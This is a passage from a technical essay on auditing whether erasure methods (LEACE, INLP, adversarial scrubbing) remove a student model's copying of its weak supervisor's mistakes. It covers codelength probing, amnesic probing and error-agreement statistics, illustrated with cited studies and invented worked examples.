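Another experiment is closer to an audit because it compares two models on the same labels. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones and probed both versions. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained model's first layer gave 92.9% accuracy and 51 kbits, and the random model's gave 90.7% and 65 kbits. The trained model's accuracy was 2.2 points higher, and its codelength was about a fifth shorter. Even this task had more than 200,000 labels, so results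 may be less stable in an audit with 4,000.

### What codelength adds to an audit

In the invented example, an auditor who looked only at the last block would see no change, since the loss is 0.80 both before and after erasure. An auditor who had only 1,000 items would conclude that the eraser had removed everything. The codelength reflects the whole learning curve. It is 180 bits longer after erasure because the probe learns the feature more slowly, though it still learns it. This matters for LEACE in particular, which can make a feature harder to learn.

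If the probe is equally confident on every item, noise in the coded labels alone gives each total a 95% interval of about ±75 bits or less, and their difference an interval of about ±100 bits. The difference of 180 bits is larger than that, but the order of the items adds more variation. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every model or averaging over several orders.

Codelength also provides a test for whether there is any signal. Suppose E were a series of fair coin flips unrelated to the activations. The probabilities a code assigns to all possible label sequences add up to at most one, so the ratio of the code's probability to the coin-flip probability averages at most one. Saving k bits means this ratio reaches 2ᵏ, which has a chance of at most 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 bits, that chance is below one in a million. Searching 64 combinations of layer and position adds only 6 bits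 to the threshold, because Alice could announce her choice in 6 bits. Exact balance makes the last labels in each class slightly predictable, which can raise the threshold by as much as 12 more bits. Near-duplicate items would invalidate the test. The test only detects whether there is any signal, and the clean-trained student would probably pass it because of question difficulty alone, so the auditor still has to run the code on every comparison model and report the differences.

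Different kinds of trace can produce the same total. A probe with a loss of 0.88 in every block after the first would also give 3,580 bits, but it would have learned a faint pattern right away, whereas the probe in the table learned a strong one late. Publishing the loss for each block distinguishes the two cases and requires no extra computation.

### Codelengths for erased representations

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, brought codelength into the evaluation of adversarial erasure. They trained BERT on a task together with a small "scrubber" network, whose output was meant to leave a discriminator as uncertain as possible about an attribute such as gender. Then they trained new probes on the scrubbed representations and reported the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the online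 codelength on Voita and Titov's schedule. On eight datasets, the scrubbed representations generally had lower F1 scores and longer codes than representations from ordinary fine-tuning. They took this as evidence of erasure.

The codelengths are less reassuring when compared with guessing, which costs 1.00 kbit per 1,000 yes/no labels:

| Attribute and data | F1, ordinary fine-tuning | F1, scrubbed | Kbits per 1,000 labels, ordinary | Kbits per 1,000 labels, scrubbed |
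| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, tweets | 81.7 | 58.2 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Gender, tweets | 68.6 | 48.6 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| Age, tweets | 59.0 | 50.5 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| Gender, biographies | 62.3 | 57.1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

All eight codes are longer than the uniform one, even where the probe predicted race well. A calibrated probe that was right 82% of the time would need only about 0.68 kbits. The probes probably overfitted and made confident mistakes, since Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran them with a software library's default settings. When codes are longer than the uniform one, extra length reflects worse overfitting and is weak evidence about erasure. On the biographies, scrubbing lowered F1 by more than five points but did not change the codelength.

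The same problem probably affects later work by Saillenfest and Lemberger, who also treat a higher codelength as better erasure. On tweets, the codelength for race was 136 kbits before erasure and between 309 and 336 after it, depending on the method. If the codes cover the roughly 160,000 training tweets, every erased representation needed about two bits per label, twice as many as guessing. On biographies, the best eraser by codelength was not the best by accuracy. FaRM, an older nonlinear method, had the longest code (236.9 kbits), but probes still predicted gender five points above the guessing rate. The cascaded version of LEOPARD with 50 dimensions had a shorter code (193.5 kbits), although it reduced probe accuracy almost to the guessing rate.

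An auditor can avoid this by calibrating the probe. Before each block, Alice and Bob set aside some of the labels already sent and use them to choose the regularisation and to shrink the probe's probabilities towards 50%. Bob can repeat every step, so the code remains valid. If the student retains no information about the labels, the codelength should be close to 4,000 bits. The auditor should also state the number of labels and the uniform codelength, because a figure in kilobits means very little without them.

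Two recent papers report codelength next to such reference values. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a forecasting model, compares the codelength for the real labels with the uniform codelength and the codelength for a control task. It also uses LEACE to test whether the model needs the concept. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, predict from an explanation whether a language model took its answer from the supplied text or from memory, a task that does not involve erasure. They report codelength in bits per label alongside a mutual-information score because they consider that score prone to overfitting.

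### Probe families and block schedules

Codelength still depends on the probe. Voita and Titov tested ten settings, all networks with one or two hidden layers, so their stability results don't cover other kinds of probe. Simai and colleagues found that different kinds can detect different amounts of information in the same erased data. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable because training procedures do differ in how efficiently they extract information. They ask only that comparisons use the same procedure.

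In an audit, Alice can run the code with several kinds of probe, pick the shortest, and tell Bob which one she used. Identifying one of four kinds takes 2 bits, so trying more probes adds almost nothing to the code length, and the auditor can report the shortest code found for each student. Each probe has to output probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier whose neighbours all agree gives the other label a probability of zero, and if that label is the true one, the code is infinitely long. Adding a small constant to each count prevents this.

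The results also depend on the block schedule. Without the boundary at 500, the total before erasure rises from 3,400 to 3,450 bits while the total after erasure stays at 3,580, so the gap shrinks from 180 to 130. The first 500 labels always take 500 bits to encode, so compression cannot exceed 8 even for a student that displays E openly. Smaller first blocks reduce this overhead but require the probe to learn from only a few items. The practical solution is to use the same schedule for all the models and publish it.

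### Loose variational bounds

Blier and Ollivier (2018) found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that, with deep networks, variational codes compressed data poorly while online codes compressed it well. The variational code's length is only an upper bound on the shortest description length, and a crude choice of β, the distribution over the model's weights, can make it far too long. Voita and Titov found that the two codes had similar lengths, with the variational code usually slightly shorter on the tagging task. They suggest that the earlier result came from the particular variational method used.

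The real tags were easy to predict, though, and at layer 1 the variational code was about 60 times shorter than the uniform one. The trace of E in an erased student will probably be much fainter. With 4,096 weights, 4,000 labels and an imprecise β, encoding any weight may take more bits than it saves on the labels. The code length will then be near 4,000 bits whether or not the student retains E, which could make erasure look more effective than it was. It seems safer to base the result on the online code and use the variational one to inspect what the probe learned.

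### Surplus description length

Codelength also grows with the dataset. If the untouched student in the example were measured on 40,000 balanced items and the loss stayed at 0.80, the total codelength would be 32,200 bits and the compression would be 1.24 instead of 1.18, even though the student was the same.

The size of the dataset can reverse which representation has the shorter code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the part-of-speech experiment with different amounts of data. ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels, but with 474,838 labels layer 1 had the shortest, and layer 0's code was 76% longer. In their theoretical example, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of d input bits, meaning whether an odd number of bits in the subset are 1. One representation contains a noisy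 copy of the label, and the other contains the raw bits. With far fewer than d examples, the noisy copy gives the better probe and the shorter code. With many more than d, a probe that solves linear equations can identify the subset from the raw bits and predict the label perfectly. An auditor with too little data would therefore rate an eraser highly even if it had only replaced an easily read trace of E with a scrambled one.

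Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the quality of the predictor instead of the amount of data. The user chooses a loss ε that counts as success, and the surplus description length adds up only the loss above it:

$$m_{\text{SDL}}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(\mathcal A,i)-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

Here L(𝒜, i) is the expected loss of a probe that procedure 𝒜 trains on i examples, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. Once the loss falls to ε, more data adds nothing to the measure. A companion measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach a loss of ε.

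Suppose the auditor sets ε at 0.85 bits, a clearly lower loss than the 0.93 bits that correspond to the clean-trained student's 65% accuracy in the earlier tables. From the block losses, the surplus is 500 × 0.15 + 500 × 0.05 = 100 bits before erasure and 500 × 0.15 + 500 × 0.15 + 1,000 × 0.13 = 280 bits after. Both figures would be the same with 40,000 items, as long as the loss stayed below 0.85 bits.

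The choice of ε remains a judgement, and the measure depends on the probe as much as ordinary codelength does. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the probe and suggest combining several probing procedures. The measure does, however, allow for insufficient data. After a clean erasure, the loss would still be 1.00 at the end of the 4,000 items, the sum would have reached 600 bits, and the auditor would report a surplus of more than 600 bits. That is a lower limit on the effort of reading E from the student, and with more clean labels a probe could still reach ε.

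## Removing the residue to see whether the student uses it

In the invented audit, a network with 10 hidden units predicts E from the erased student with 71% accuracy, five points better than from the clean-trained student. This residue might not affect the student's answers, because the later layers may not use it. The auditor can test this by removing the residue, running the rest of the student on the altered activations and checking whether the answers change.

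### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They wanted to know which linguistic properties the model relies on when it predicts a word, such as the word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Collect the model's representations of many words (they used 100,000) and train a linear classifier to predict the property from them.
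2. The classifier's weights pick out up to one direction per class. Delete these directions from every representation by projecting it onto the nullspace of the weights, the subspace in which the classifier sees no differences.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left. It will usually find other, weaker directions. Delete those too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common class on held-out data.
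5. Combine the deletions into one matrix, apply it to the model's representations and let the model finish its prediction.

If Rᵢ is the projection onto the directions from round i, the combined matrix is

$$P=I-(R_0+R_1+\dots+R_n)$$

Such a large edit could hurt any model, so they ran two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. In the second, they restored the property by appending 32 numbers encoding the word's true label to each edited representation, then retraining the next layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

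Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes the task easy.) The other columns show its accuracy after each intervention:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | After random removal | After INLP | After restoring the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
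| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

Probes predicted phrase starts more accurately than dependency labels. Yet removing phrase starts made BERT's predictions slightly better, while removing dependency labels made them far worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the result for phrase starts is enough to show that a model can hold easily readable information without needing it at the point where it was removed.

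The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. The six properties rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, so some may look more important partly because more directions were removed. For dependency labels, INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The random control left the model at 12% accuracy, so the comparison was with a model that barely worked.

In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words. Removing the coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An average over all words would hide this difference. Auditors have a similar reason to score the items the supervisor got wrong separately from the rest.

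### Smaller cuts

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and compared INLP with LEACE and mean projection, which need only one direction per class. Mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of a given class. INLP made 779, 765 and 240 projections for the three properties. The other two methods made 41, 45 and 12. Each cell shows word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after an equal number of random projections:

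| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP experiment can't show that BERT uses those properties. This is partly because the control removed 779 random directions from a space of 768 dimensions, which probably left nothing of the representation. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the property lowered it by between 4 and 29 points. Restoring the property also worked better with these methods. For dependency labels, accuracy returned to about 96.7% after either one, compared with 87.1% after INLP. Dobrzeniecka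 and colleagues conclude that INLP makes random changes to a representation while it removes the property, and that the newer methods are more targeted.

One suggestion is to try mean projection first because it takes less compute, but a few outliers can shift a class average and send the projection in the wrong direction. LEACE seems the better choice for an audit of E, since the auditor has already fitted it.

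### Keeping only the probed directions

A targeted method removes very little when the property has only two values, as E does, which creates a different problem. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their test set, the right answer depends only on the relation between two phrases (for example, "dog" is more specific than "animal") and on whether the surrounding sentence preserves that relation or reverses it, as a negation would. One of the models, a version of RoBERTa, scored 79.8% before INLP removed both properties at once and 80.1% after. When they removed the right answer itself, so that linear probes could no longer predict it, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

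It is implausible here that the model uses neither property, though that would be the usual reading. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the representation holds redundant copies and that INLP deleted too few directions to matter. The nonlinear hidden layer in RoBERTa's standard classification head may also have used information that the linear probes missed. A purely linear output layer could hardly have kept its accuracy, because a probe could have used the same weights.

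Their alternative, which they call mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the INLP classifiers found and deletes everything else by multiplying each representation by R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ. They added the directions back round by round. Accuracy rose much faster than with random directions when the classifiers had targeted the right answer or both properties together, and nearly as fast when they had targeted the relation between the phrases. When the classifiers had targeted only the sentence context, accuracy rose little faster than with random directions.

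The random results also varied widely. Three random directions were sometimes enough to match the full model, and at other times they left the model far worse. A single random baseline can mislead, so an auditor should draw many.

In the original student, before any erasure, the mnestic edit keeps only the directions that encode the supervisor's answer. If the student's later layers can turn those directions into an answer, the student will copy its supervisor, reaching about 80% accuracy and repeating nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes. If it guesses instead, the later layers can't use these directions alone. Copying would show only that the student can use the information, since with its full representation it might rely on something else.

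### Readable but unused, and the reverse

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what a probe can read with what an intervention changes. None of them involves a weak supervisor.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could estimate from the activations how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. The models depended on a single attention link, from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Blocking this link lowered the share of correct long-distance pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

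Even this small model makes some use of nesting depth. Further experiments found that depth and distance both help determine where the model attends. The probes read the activations after the second layer, when the model had already found the matching bracket, so the deletion probably came too late to matter. A removal experiment on a student could fail in the same way if it edits a layer after the one where the student uses E.

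Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. Their vision model counts the objects in an image and keeps a separate representation for each patch. To test whether a patch matters, they ran the model on two images with different numbers of objects, copied the patch's representation from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from one object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the patch did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but copying one patch could change the prediction from 1 to 2.

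The second mismatch matters more for an audit, because a poor probe score would normally end the audit early. Perhaps each patch held a fragment of the count and the model combined the fragments. If so, a probe on any one position would underestimate the information in the whole model, and a student could spread E over its tokens in the same way. (The experiment covered one model and 20 image pairs.)

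Probe accuracy doesn't reliably show where to intervene either, because the layer where a probe reads E best may not be the one where removing E changes the answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, although the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5.

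*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. By step 1,000, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in all of them. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and, for comparison, random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the probe's direction had no larger effect than random directions would. In four it moved the answer the wrong way, and the single positive result could easily be chance. Adding the direction more strongly didn't help. However, adding a direction at one layer is a different test from removing the variable, and a model could show no effect from the addition and still depend on the variable.

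In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary (here, 16,384 features), and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about an eighth of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

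Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses, although most of the probe's strongest features contributed little. An auditor who removed only the features that a probe of E weights most heavily might therefore see a small effect and underestimate how much the student depends on E.

### Adapting the test to the student

If the eraser edits activations, as LEACE does, then erasing E from the original student is already an amnesic intervention, and the auditor only has to compare the student's answers with and without the eraser to see whether the student used what was removed. Adversarial erasure doesn't allow this comparison, because it retrains the student. Elazar and colleagues chose INLP over adversarial training partly for this reason.

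This comparison doesn't show whether the student uses what the eraser left behind. Testing that requires a second intervention to remove the residue, and INLP can't do it. After complete linear erasure, its first classifier would do no better than guessing, so the procedure would stop before deleting anything. The residue must be at some other layer or token, or in a nonlinear form.

Other layers are worth checking first. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so the model had largely rebuilt it. If a student also rebuilds E, the auditor can remove it with a linear eraser at the layer where it reappears.

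Removing a nonlinear residue requires a nonlinear eraser whose output fits back into the student, which rules out some strong methods. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of encoders that make the representation gradually less dependent on the unwanted attribute. Avitan and colleagues point out that the output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, so the student's next layer might not accept it. Their method, MANCE, keeps the number of dimensions the same and can run after LEACE, so it suits this step.

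Three precautions are specific to E.

- The eraser should again work against a separate probe for each true class, but it should apply both probes' edits to every item. If it used the clean label to choose the edit, the edit itself would tell the later layers the right answer.
- Some erasers, including Akbari and colleagues' method, can train on task labels to preserve task information. With clean labels, such an eraser could make the truth easier to read. The student's accuracy might then rise even if it had never used the residue.
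- The removal should stop when new probes predict E no better than they do from the clean-trained student (66% in the example). Going down to 50% would also remove the student's representation of difficulty.

The auditor then records two changes. One is in accuracy, and the other is in error agreement, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Each needs comparing with the effect of a random edit of equal size. For a linear eraser, that means deleting the same number of random directions. For a nonlinear one, it means moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. These invented results use the 5,000 test items, of which the supervisor got 1,000 wrong:

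| Edit to the erased student | Supervisor's mistakes repeated | Mistakes on the other 4,000 items | Error agreement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600 | 150 | 60% | 85.0% |
| Random edit of equal size | 600 | 160 | 60% | 84.8% |
| Residue removed, case A | 500 | 165 | 50% | 86.7% |
| Residue removed, case B | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 70.0% |

In case A, the student had been using the residue to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. In case B, the eraser damaged the student. Error agreement is the same in both cases because damage can also lower it. A student that guesses at random on yes/no questions repeats half of its supervisor's mistakes. The auditor therefore needs the student's accuracy to tell the cases apart. The 10-point fall in error agreement is large enough to trust. If the edit corrected 140 of the repeated mistakes and introduced 40 new ones, the 95% interval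 for the fall would be about ±2.6 points.

### When removal changes nothing

If neither error agreement nor accuracy changes, the student may still be using information about E that the edit missed. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that stores the same information twice. A probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other, so an edit guided by the probe doesn't change the model's output. The paper estimates how much BERT's representation reveals about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the vector held 2.2 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

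Their remedy is to hide a random part of the input from the probe at each training step, which forces the probe to learn every copy of the information. With these probes, they found that a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions uses syntax, which an earlier method had missed. An auditor could train the probes that guide a nonlinear eraser in the same way.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation in many later layers of several models.

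Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components don't react to an ablation. In four models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 opposed this signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the output changes less than the signal's importance would suggest.

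In Llama-3-8B, even replacing the main neuron's signal with its opposite reduced the average preference for the right answer only to about 47% of its original strength. A test that counted only changed answers could have missed most of this reduction. An auditor should therefore also record the student's margin, the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no", which can shrink long before an answer flips.

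Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of the edit instead of making a single deletion. With a linear edit, the auditor can simply subtract half of the targeted component, then all of it, then twice as much, which reverses it. If the student uses the information, its margin should change steadily with the strength of the edit. The reversal should also make the student fail on questions that the supervisor got right, which provide four times as many items to measure.

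Reversal also has an advantage in completeness, the degree to which a separate probe confirms the intended change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored edits to BERT from 0 to 1 on completeness and on selectivity, the degree to which other properties stay as they were. At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while a method that uses INLP's classifiers to push each activation to the opposite side of the boundary scored 1.00 and 0.72. INLP's low completeness may partly reflect that the probes had never seen activations with the property missing, since no real sentence has, for instance, a subject that is neither singular nor plural. After complete linear erasure, however, no linear component is left to reverse, and the nonlinear alternatives cause more side effects.

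### When removal changes too much

A large effect is equally ambiguous if the edit damages other information. Canby and colleagues tested nonlinear edits that pushed each activation until a small network changed its prediction. These edits had a completeness of 0.73 to 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40. Nonlinear edits worked better than linear ones up to layer 9 of BERT's 12, which suggests that an auditor should use them in the early and middle layers.

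Random edits also have to match in size, not just in number of directions. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the 16 features closest to the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, and editing them changed about 6% of the answers. The 16 shared features made up only 5.7%, but editing them changed 12%. If the larger edit had also changed more answers, its size alone could have explained the difference.

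The direction of the changes also matters. In one of their tests, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A similar shift in a student could look like reduced copying if the supervisor made more mistakes on one true class than the other. If most of those mistakes were wrong "yes" answers, a student that had only become more likely to answer "no" would repeat fewer of them. Reporting error agreement separately for each true class would reveal this, because agreement would fall in one class and rise in the other.

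The auditor can also run the student after every round of nonlinear erasure, much as Akbari and colleagues track how much task performance a model loses as erasure proceeds. If error agreement falls early while accuracy on the items the supervisor got right holds steady, the student was probably using the residue. If error agreement changes only when that accuracy collapses, damage is the more likely cause. The earlier damage check on the clean-trained student applies here too, with the same number of rounds.

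To restore the erased information when the target is E, the auditor attaches the weak label, rather than E itself, to each edited activation and retrains the later layers to reproduce the student's earlier answers. Attaching E would work less well, because the later layers would have to combine it with the true answer to recover the supervisor's label. The benchmark should be the unedited student, retrained with the same extra input, since any student can benefit from being given the weak label. When Elazar and colleagues attached the true linguistic labels to BERT's unedited representations and retrained, word prediction improved by 3 to 4 points. If the edited student still falls short of the benchmark, the eraser removed more than information about the supervisor.

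## Testing whether the student still repeats the supervisor's mistakes

The removal experiments used error agreement, the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student gives the same wrong answer. An auditor can measure it using only the two models' answers and the clean labels, so it works the same way after any kind of erasure. It is hard to know, however, how much agreement to expect from a student that never learned its supervisor's mistakes.

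### Two students with the same accuracy

Suppose two versions of the hypothetical student each get 8,500 of the 10,000 items right. The first errs independently of the supervisor, so it misses 15% of all items, including 300 of the 2,000 the supervisor got wrong. The second misses 1,200 of those 2,000 and only 300 of the other 8,000, which are the erased student's error rates in the removal experiments. The clean-trained student, as assumed earlier, misses 40% of the items the supervisor got wrong and 2.5% of the rest.

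| | Independent student | Copying student | Clean-trained student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on the supervisor's 2,000 mistakes | 300 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Wrong on the other 8,000 items | 1,200 | 300 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Error agreement | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| Overall agreement with the supervisor | 71% | 89% | 86% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Copying rate | 0 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

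Overall agreement counts the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Even the independent student reaches 71%, because two fairly accurate models often agree by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared image-recognition networks with people. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, independent models agree on a share

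$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the observed agreement. Here c_exp is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71, so the copying student scores (0.89 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.62.

The corrected score still depends on accuracy. If all of a student's mistakes were inherited, it would score 0.83, not 1, at 85% accuracy and only 0.35 at 95%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more interpretable version, which assumes that one model copies another with some fixed probability and otherwise answers independently. That probability can be derived from κ and the two accuracies. For a yes/no task, it equals the student's error rate on the supervisor's mistakes minus its error rate on the other items. For the copying student, that is 60% − 3.75%, or about 56%.

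They recommend using a test set on which the reference model got exactly half the items right, because κ then equals the copying rate regardless of the other model's accuracy. The balanced sample from the probing experiments already has this property, so the auditor can reuse it.

A copying rate above zero doesn't show that the student copied its supervisor. Geirhos and colleagues found that sixteen image networks shared more mistakes with one another than people did, although none had trained on another's answers. They argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. The clean-trained student in the table never trained on weak labels, but its copying rate is 0.38 because many questions that are hard for the supervisor are also hard for it. The figure to report is therefore the copying student's excess error agreement over the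 clean-trained student, which is 20 points.

Klein and colleagues also measure how noisy κ is by resampling the test items many times and recomputing the score each time. With 400 items, the 95% interval for κ still spans about 0.2, and many published differences between vision models turned out not to be statistically significant. In the invented audit, the 5,000 test items contain 1,000 supervisor mistakes, which gives error agreement an interval of about ±3 points. With only 100 mistakes, it would be ±10. Klein and colleagues' significance test checks whether two models err independently, which almost no two competent models do, so an auditor should instead test the surplus over the clean-trained student.

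### What copying costs

Accuracy connects error agreement to PGR. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate, a the student's error agreement and b its error rate on the items the supervisor got right. In a yes/no task, the student's gain over its supervisor is the share of mistakes it corrects minus the share of new ones it makes:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\varepsilon(1-a)-(1-\varepsilon)\,b}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

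The copying student corrects 800 of the supervisor's mistakes and makes 300 new ones, while the independent student corrects 1,700 and makes 1,200 new ones. Both therefore get 500 more answers right than the supervisor and have the same performance gap recovered (PGR), 0.5.

If the copying student's other errors stay fixed, lowering its error agreement by 10 points corrects 200 more answers, which raises accuracy by 2 points to 87% and PGR by 0.2 to 0.7. Matching the clean-trained student's 40% error agreement would raise accuracy to 89% and PGR to 0.9. But erasure rarely leaves the other errors fixed. If it raised the error rate on the items the supervisor got right from 3.75% to 6.25%, the student would make 200 new mistakes, cancelling the gain from the 10-point fall.

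Copying matters most on questions the student could have answered correctly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured this by splitting the test items according to whether the supervisor and the clean-trained model were right. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the clean-trained model got right, weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time on average and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. In the invented example, if the copying student misses everything the clean-trained one misses, it repeats 400 of the 1,200 mistakes that the clean-trained student corrects, or 33%. Those 400 answers account for four of the five points between it and the ceiling. Two clean-trained models would also disagree on some items, so the auditor should train a second one with a different random seed and compute the same share for it.

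The students were also right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the clean-trained model got wrong. Some of these successes are probably luck, but others may come from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The study estimates that students could reach 89.2% accuracy if they kept all such knowledge, compared with 86.3% for training on clean labels. An eraser that suppresses the supervisor's answers would tend to remove any such knowledge along with the mistakes, so an audit should report accuracy both on these items and on the items the supervisor got wrong.

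Overall agreement can be measured without clean labels, but *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that agreement on unlabelled data can't, in general, show how much of a supervisor's error the student inherits. In the table, the clean-trained student agrees with the supervisor on 86% of items and the copying student on 89%, but their error agreement differs by 20 points.

### Tasks with more than two answers

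A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying on a four-option question than on a yes/no question. Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same answer, while two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Language models choose the same wrong answer far more often than guessing would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company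 Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

Some of the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes comes from attractive wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The baseline therefore has to come from the clean-trained student, not a formula. Suppose that on a four-option task the clean-trained student misses 40% of the questions the supervisor got wrong, and picks the supervisor's wrong answer on 60% of those, for an error agreement of 24%. If the audited student misses 60% and picks the supervisor's wrong answer on 90% of those, its error agreement is 54%. The surplus is 30 points, compared with 20 if we counted only whether each model was wrong.

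*Great Models Think Alike* also builds a measure for such tasks, which it calls CAPA. It replaces the observed agreement in κ with the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own distribution over the options. The expected agreement assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options:

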